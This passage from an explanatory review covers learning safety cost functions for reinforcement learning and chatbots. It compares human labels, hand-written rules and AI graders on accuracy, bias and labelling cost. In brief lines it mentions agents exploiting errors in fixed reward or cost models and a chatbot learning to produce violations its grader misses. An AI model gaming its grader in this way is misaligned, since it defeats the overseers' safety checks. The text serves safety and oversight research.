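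*SafeDojo* (2026) does something similar for robot arms. A small network learned from 1,500 simulated runs, half of them with collisions, to predict whether a planned movement will hit an obstacle. The robot then practised inside a learned video model of the world, with these predictions as its safety cost. On the benchmark's main level, it completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than with the best competing method.

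These models can warn earlier than a contact sensor. But because they learn from recorded collisions, they don't replace human judgment about dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. Their examples may never include, for instance, an aggressive lane change that forces another driver to brake.

### Learning a cost for harmful text

AI graders have advanced the most with text. A chatbot's action is a whole response, which the evaluator can read in full, so there is usually no need to work out which of a thousand steps caused the label.

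*Safe RLHF* (2023) showed how to train a chatbot with a separate safety cost, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers collected these labels over several rounds as the chatbot changed. They used the helpfulness comparisons to train a reward model and the harm labels to train a cost model.

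*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the loss for the cost model. For a pair in which response A is more harmful than response B, it is

−log σ(c_A − c_B) − log σ(s_A c_A) − log σ(s_B c_B),

where c is the learned cost of a response, and s is +1 if people marked it unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The comparison term gives A a higher cost than B. The other two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which is the same device that PbCRL uses to locate the cost limit.

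Suppose A is unsafe with a cost of 1.5, and B is safe with a cost of −1. All three terms are small, and the loss is about 0.6. If people had marked A as safe, A's own term would rise from 0.2 to 1.7, and training would lower A's cost towards the safe side. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes the human-labelled dataset behind this work, used PPO-Lagrangian to train a chatbot with the two models, and the chatbot's learned costs fell.

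*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the comparison term because it gives one of two harmless responses a higher cost. This isn't a problem if both costs stay below zero, as −3 and −1 do. But comparisons can outnumber the safe-or-unsafe labels. Ten responses to one question have ten labels and 45 possible pairs, so the comparisons could push a harmless response's cost above zero.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to keep the cost below its limit with high probability. But it measures harm with a cost model trained on human labels, so the guarantee can't correct wrong labels.

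For *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset in the same series, GPT-4 analysed each question and answer and recommended labels to the human annotators. This probably made the labels more consistent, but annotators who see a recommendation first can no longer check it independently, and may be more likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

### How well do AI graders agree with people?

A high rate of agreement can overstate how well an AI grader matches human judgment. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an AI grader with human annotators on 100 conversations between a client and a simulated counsellor. They agreed in 78% to 87% of cases, and the grader caught 92% to 95% of the conversations that people considered harmful. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

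The following made-up counts fit all of those figures:

| | AI: harmful | AI: safe |
|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 79 | 6 |
| People: safe | 9 | 6 |

The grader agrees with people in 85 of 100 cases and misses only 7% of the harmful conversations, but it flags 9 of the 15 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 60%. With single-step labels, RLSF can tolerate a false-alarm rate of almost half, so with this grader it would penalise harmless behaviour. Anyone who uses AI labels for a cost function should measure missed violations and false alarms separately.

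Other AI graders are too lenient. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether responses respect human rights, AI judges reproduced human labels fairly consistently, but Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. Fanar's ratio of misses to false alarms was between 14 and 20 to one, and fell to about five to one when it was given worked examples. One judge's safety filter also made it refuse to grade many of the violations, which are the cases where labels matter most for learning a cost function.

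An AI judge's reliability depends heavily on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges were fairly reliable on overt harm such as violence, but unreliable on advice in regulated areas such as finance. The judges' consistency also varied with language and writing style, and different judges often disagreed about the same response.

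*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found a similar weakness with intermediate cases. The AI's labels matched one human rater's on 35 of the 38 responses the rater classed as compliance and 18 of the 21 classed as refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 classed as safe help. With a single rater, the study can't show whether the rater or the AI was right, but a grader that handles only clear cases well could teach a chatbot to refuse too often or too rarely.

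The study used three versions of the AI judge, which all agreed on 75% of responses. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the versions were the same model with differently worded instructions. They probably made many of the same mistakes, which a majority vote would not correct. Using models from different developers is likely to help more, especially if a person reviews the cases where they disagree.

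AI graders also have biases. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) cites earlier research showing that they give better grades to longer answers and to text from models similar to themselves, and that the order in which they see two answers affects their judgement. Showing the grader each pair in both orders reduces the effect of order. The bias towards similar models is harder to correct when the chatbot and its grader come from the same developer, because the grader may overlook faults they share. These biases do more harm in training than in a one-off evaluation. If longer answers receive lower costs, for example, the chatbot can learn to write longer answers instead of safer ones.

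### The human standard is uncertain too

People often disagree with each other about what is harmful. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 judgments, or 27%. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and hardly at all about pity. When another person settled the disputed cases, the share of responses rated harmful rose from 17.5% to 23.6%. An AI grader that disagreed with one annotator a quarter of the time would do about as well as another annotator.

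Some disagreements come from different definitions of "safe". *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined labels from PKU-SafeRLHF under a stricter rule. Most of the labels that changed were for responses that stated facts neutrally but could still help someone do harm. The original annotators had called these responses safe because of their wording, while the stricter rule was based on what the information made possible. Someone has to decide which rule applies and include it in the grader's instructions, because a better model can't resolve this kind of disagreement.

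Human labels can still improve training on borderline cases. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. They agreed only moderately (kappa 0.55), but a classifier trained on their combined labels scored 0.811 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the original labels. Adding people's short descriptions of what each user wanted raised the score to 0.822. The gains are small, but they suggest that people's time is best spent on cases that are hard for AI graders.

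For text, an AI grader can therefore reasonably label most responses while people check a sample from every category of harm. The sample should include responses the grader labeled safe, because reviewing only the flagged ones would never reveal a missed violation. The checks also have to continue during training, since the chatbot may learn to produce violations the grader misses.

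## What does each kind of feedback cost, and how can the bill be cut?

Human feedback takes time for every label, while most of the work for an automatic rule comes before the first label. Which takes less work overall depends mainly on how many labels the cost function needs. In RLSF's experiments, that number ranged from under a thousand to nearly eight million.

### A formula for the overseer's time

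Saunders and colleagues estimated how long a person has to watch an agent before a classifier can take over:

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the average time the person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic observations the classifier needs.

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which multiply to about 15,900 seconds, or a little over four hours. The forbidden zone was simple enough to learn from 120 examples, and nearly all the time went on the 19,800 harmless observations between them.

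ρ was this low only because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseers had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour working days.

People still have reasons to oversee an agent that already avoids the danger. For example, it may have learned to do so in a simulator, and nobody can be sure it will behave the same way on a real road. Saunders and colleagues point out that, under the formula, an agent that learns faster from its mistakes can need more human time, because it becomes careful before the person has seen enough mistakes.

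Rare dangers also increase the time a person must spend watching. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need two and a half years to watch them all.

### Faster labels and more frequent danger

Xu and colleagues used the same formula for their puck, robot arm and four-legged robot. Their labels took about 0.1 seconds each, because the overseer only had to mark the obstacle itself. Saunders and colleagues regard 0.1 seconds as roughly the limit of human speed, so simpler questions would save little more time.

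Yet the oversight took about three hours for the puck and the arm, and five for the four-legged robot. At 0.1 seconds per label, that is 108,000 to 180,000 labels, five to nine times as many as in Pong, which offset the time saved on each label.

Xu and colleagues kept the number from growing further by making the agent encounter danger more often. They hid the penalty for hitting obstacles, so the agent didn't quickly learn to avoid them, and sometimes started the agent right next to one. If similar methods had cut ρ in Pong from 166 to 20, the overseers would have finished in about half an hour.

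Seeking out danger is fine in a simulator, or where a person reliably blocks the dangerous action. But when RLSF has only one label for a long run, many extra unsafe runs would make more of the harmless states look dangerous.

### What RLSF would ask of a person

Chirra and colleagues report how many runs their algorithm showed to the evaluator in each task. A script gave all the labels, so the times below only illustrate how long a person might take to give them. One column uses the 0.8 seconds per label from Pong. The other gives the time needed to watch the runs once if played at 20 steps per second.

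| Task | Runs shown | Labels | Time at 0.8 seconds per label | Time to watch every run once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 890 | 12 minutes | 6 hours |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 4,170 | 56 minutes | 58 hours |
| Driving, lane change | 3,511 | 351,000 | 78 hours | 5 hours |
| Driving, blocked road | 6,242 | 624,000 | 139 hours | 9 hours |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 7.9 million | 1,754 hours | 110 hours |

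For Point Circle and Walker2d, which need one label per run, the watching time is the more realistic estimate. The 0.8-second figure comes from people looking at single frames of a game, and nobody can judge a 500-step run that quickly.

Point Goal needs a label for each of the 1,000 steps in a run. At 0.8 seconds per label, that is 73 days of nonstop work. A reviewer could save time by marking only where each collision starts and ends and labeling the rest safe. If this took two minutes per run, the total would be 263 hours, or between six and seven working weeks. The labels would be less exact, because at 20 steps per second, marking a collision a quarter of a second late mislabels five steps. This error matters in Point Goal because contacts are brief.

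These figures are for a single training run, and Chirra and colleagues trained each policy six times. An engineer who changes a setting and restarts training needs a new set of labels, unless the old ones still cover the new policy's behavior.

### The price of a human label

Balsells and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.50 for a set of 12 comparisons, which took about two minutes, or about $15 an hour. In their simulated navigation experiment, four of the 12 questions only checked that the worker had understood the task, leaving eight useful labels at about 6 cents each. At this price, the 453 labels for their living-room robot would have cost about $28.

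Judging danger in a moving scene takes longer than comparing two positions of a robot, so an hourly wage gives a better estimate. At $15 an hour, watching the Point Circle runs would cost about $90. Point Goal would cost about $3,900 with the two-minute review and $26,000 with a separate decision on every step.

A labeler's wage depends on how much expertise the labels require. In the simulated navigation task, Balsells and colleagues got similar performance with labels from experts and non-experts, whether one person gave all the labels or a crowd shared them. But that task only required judging which of two positions was closer to a goal, which almost anyone can do. Spotting a subtle hazard in traffic may take a driving instructor, who would charge more.

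### The price of an automatic label

A rule that reads a simulator's state costs almost nothing per label, and computing is cheap compared with the human time in the table. Li and colleagues needed about five hours per training run on a computer with one high-end gaming graphics card, and Chirra and colleagues ran their full set of experiments in about two weeks on four professional cards. The cost rules for these tasks were a few lines of code, but an engineer would need much longer to write a rule for aggressive lane changes.

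If an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs two weeks to write and test such a rule, the rule costs $8,000, which would buy 533 hours of human review at $15 an hour. For a task like Point Circle, human review would be far cheaper than the rule. For Point Goal with the two-minute review, human review would be cheaper for one or two training runs, and the rule would be cheaper for three or more. These prices are assumptions, but a rule should generally save money when a team trains many policies, provided that somebody can write it.

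AI models fall in between, because each call costs money but nobody has to write a formula. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models to imitate people who compare two chatbot answers. A thousand labels cost $6, by their estimate 50 times cheaper than crowd workers, and a basic version based on GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The price is from 2023 and applies to text, so it is a poor guide to the cost of having a model judge a drive today.

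Even a low price per call adds up when every step needs a call. At $6 per thousand calls, labelling all the steps in Point Goal would cost about $47,000, more than having a person judge each step separately. Smaller models cost much less to run. At 7 milliseconds per frame, CLIP could score all 7.9 million steps in about 15 hours on one chip. But its scores followed the general look of the scene and not the hazards, so the saving would be worthless. A budget for AI labels therefore also has to include human labels to check them.

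### Showing people only unfamiliar runs

The agent produces far more runs than anyone wants to watch, and most of them resemble earlier ones. RLSF therefore uses novelty sampling, which shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough unfamiliar states.

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. The algorithm needs a way to group similar states, and it uses a technique called SimHash. This turns a state s, which is a list of numbers, into a short code of plus and minus signs:

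code = sign(A × s).

A is a table of random numbers that the algorithm draws once at the start. Each row of A gives a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and the code records whether each sum is positive or negative.

For example, suppose a state has two numbers and A has the rows (1, −1), (0.5, 2) and (−2, 1). The state (3, 1) gives the sums 2, 3.5 and −5, so its code is + + −. The nearby state (2.8, 1.2) gives 1.6, 3.8 and −4.4, so it has the same code. The state (−1, 2) gives −3, 3.5 and 4, so its code is − + +.

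The algorithm counts how often each code occurs in the runs it has shown to the evaluator. It treats a state as new if its code has a count of zero, and it sends the evaluator any run with at least a chosen number of new states. Longer codes divide the states more finely, so more runs go to the evaluator. Two states whose directions differ by 10 degrees have the same 8-sign code about 63% of the time, but the same 32-sign code only 16% of the time.

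Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling, which used feedback on roughly 1,950 runs, with four alternatives limited to 2,000 runs each. The alternatives selected runs either at random or by how uncertain the cost network was about them, and requested feedback either evenly over training or more often early on. Selecting by uncertainty worked better than selecting at random, and requesting more feedback early worked better than spreading it evenly, but novelty sampling did better than all four.

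A likely reason is that a neural network can be confidently wrong about states it has never seen, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to where it needs feedback. In a separate test, the cost network was less accurate on unfamiliar runs. The comparison had only three training runs per method, and a script answered the questions.

Novelty sampling also reduces the number of questions automatically as the agent runs out of new places to visit, but the total can't be known in advance. On the blocked-road task, the number of runs shown for feedback varied considerably from one training run to another.

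On hard tasks, novelty sampling may only modestly reduce the amount of feedback needed. Chirra and colleagues show the behaviour of a Point Goal policy after 20 million steps, or 20,000 runs. If training stopped there, the evaluator would still have to label about 39% of the runs. An automatic rule that takes a tenth of a second per step would need 23 days on one processor to score every step. If it scored the same fraction of runs, it would need nine days.

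### What novelty sampling can miss

The algorithm checks whether states are new and ignores actions, because including actions made the results worse. So a violent swerve from a familiar position doesn't count as new, although the position the car ends up in might.

SimHash also ignores the overall scale of a state's numbers. In the example, (6, 2) has the same code as (3, 1) because doubling a state doubles every sum without changing its sign. If a state consisted only of the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed, a car twice as far away and twice as fast would be treated as familiar. But it would be in more danger, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Real states contain many more numbers, so such exact scaling is unlikely, but checking which states share a code is still worthwhile.

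These gaps matter more when a person has to prevent accidents. Saunders and colleagues suggest that an overseer could take a break while the agent is far from danger or in a region it has already explored. The system that calls the overseer back must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe. As a safer option for some environments, they propose that the system block any action that might lead somewhere unfamiliar and let a person review it later. The person no longer has to react quickly, but the agent has to wait or do something else until the review.

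### Reusing a cost function

A second robot may need no new labels if it can reuse the first robot's cost function. In the experiment by Chirra and colleagues, the Doggo robot was about as safe with the cost function learned for the Point robot as with the true cost, but it earned 17% to 26% less reward. That loss may be acceptable to a team facing thousands of hours of labelling.

The saving also helps within a single project. Saunders and colleagues note that researchers usually try several learning algorithms on the same task, and one classifier can oversee them all, as it did in Pong.

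A cost function that doesn't depend on the robot's body can be reused on a second robot, but it can't penalise dangers specific to the new body, such as a four-legged robot falling over. The second robot may also learn to exploit errors in a fixed cost function, as some Atari agents did with frozen reward models, so part of the saving from reuse should go on labelling a sample of its runs.

### Collecting most labels before training

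Collecting labels during training is inconvenient as well as expensive, because either people have to be available when the algorithm needs them or the training has to wait. PbCRL reduces this problem by training its cost function in two stages. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it used 18,000 of its 20,000 queries on stored recordings before the policy started to learn, and the other 2,000 on new runs during training.

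The total number of labels stays the same, so the wage bill does too, but the number of people who have to be on call changes. PbCRL's second stage took about 3.5 hours, so collecting 2,000 answers in that time would require one every six seconds. A method that asked for all 20,000 answers during a six-hour training run would need almost one per second. If each answer took ten seconds, as in the crowd-worker experiment, PbCRL would need two people on call and the other method would need ten. Comparing two long runs would take longer, so both would need more people. Li and colleagues avoided the issue by using a script for both stages.

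The live queries were only a tenth of the total but made an important difference:

| Task | Cost limit | Cost, stored labels only | Cost, with live labels | Reward, stored labels only | Reward, with live labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 22.7 | 18.5 | 24.8 | 23.4 |
| Push | 35 | 37.5 | 34.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

With stored labels alone, the average cost was over the limit on both tasks. The live stage brought it below the limit, but reward fell slightly on Goal and more on Push. Some of the improvement may come from the dead zone, which PbCRL adjusts only during the live stage.

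Stored recordings help only if they contain enough dangerous scenes. Xu and colleagues expect that old logs that include catastrophes would save a lot of human time. A company's recordings of careful human drivers contain very few catastrophes. A reviewer would watch thousands of harmless scenes for each useful one, much like someone overseeing the Pong agent that already avoided the forbidden zone.

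### Dividing the work between people and machines

For a car, a rule can record collisions, speeding and short distances to other vehicles in every run, so people can concentrate on manoeuvres that no rule covers. When one RLSF label covers a whole run, people can also skip any run in which a reliable rule has already detected a violation, because one unsafe step is enough to label the whole run unsafe.

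Suppose training produces 20,000 runs of 1,000 steps, and 8,000 of them contain enough unfamiliar states to be selected for review. Watching all 8,000 at 20 steps per second would take 111 hours. If the rule finds a violation in 5,000 of them, people would have to watch only the other 3,000, which would take 42 hours. They should also watch a random sample of the familiar runs that passed the rule, in case novelty sampling missed something. A sample of 500 would add seven hours.

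A designer could instead keep the two kinds of danger separate, with one cost function for the rule and another that learns from people. The policy then has to satisfy

C_rule ≤ d₁ and C_human ≤ d₂,

and each limit gets its own multiplier λ. This way, a person's mistake can't weaken the limit on collisions. The designer can also set that limit close to zero while tolerating a few uncomfortable lane changes. The disadvantages are a second multiplier to tune and more human work, since a run with a collision may also contain a bad lane change that the second cost function should learn from.

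*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) tested a related way of dividing the work, but for rewards rather than safety costs. The environment supplies a reward at every step, and after each run several trainers label only the few actions the agent is least sure of as "right" or "wrong". The method also estimates each trainer's reliability.

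The effect of an answer depends on how reliable the trainer is. In the single-trainer version, where the trainer is right with probability C, each "right" multiplies the odds in favour of an action by C/(1 − C). For a trainer who is right 80% of the time, the factor is 4. Suppose the agent is choosing between overtaking and waiting, and estimates from its own experience that overtaking has a 55% chance of being better. One "right" from this trainer raises that to 83%. If the agent had already been 98% sure, the same answer would have raised it only to 99.5%, so there would have been little point in asking.

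Erskine and colleagues tried the method on three simple games and on blood glucose control in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Asking about uncertain actions sped up learning in most tasks, and the method did better than the alternatives on glucose control. The results are preliminary, and the researchers used a trained program in place of human trainers.

This way of choosing questions can miss dangerous actions. The agent requests feedback when it is uncertain which action earns the most reward, so if it is certain that running a red light is fastest, it will never request feedback about the red light. A safety version should choose its questions by uncertainty about the danger or, as RLSF does, by novelty.

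ShieldVLA (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses an AI model to rate every frame, plus one label for each run. If a person gave that label, they would make one judgment per run instead of hundreds. But the label would only move the threshold between safe and unsafe ratings. If the model gave low ratings to an aggressive lane change, moving the threshold far enough to catch it would also flag many harmless frames.

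People could therefore be more useful reviewing runs where the automatic sources disagree, for example when the AI model rates a run as dangerous and the rule doesn't flag it. Reviewing only those runs would overlook hazards that both the model and the rule miss, so people still need to review some of the runs that both rate as safe.
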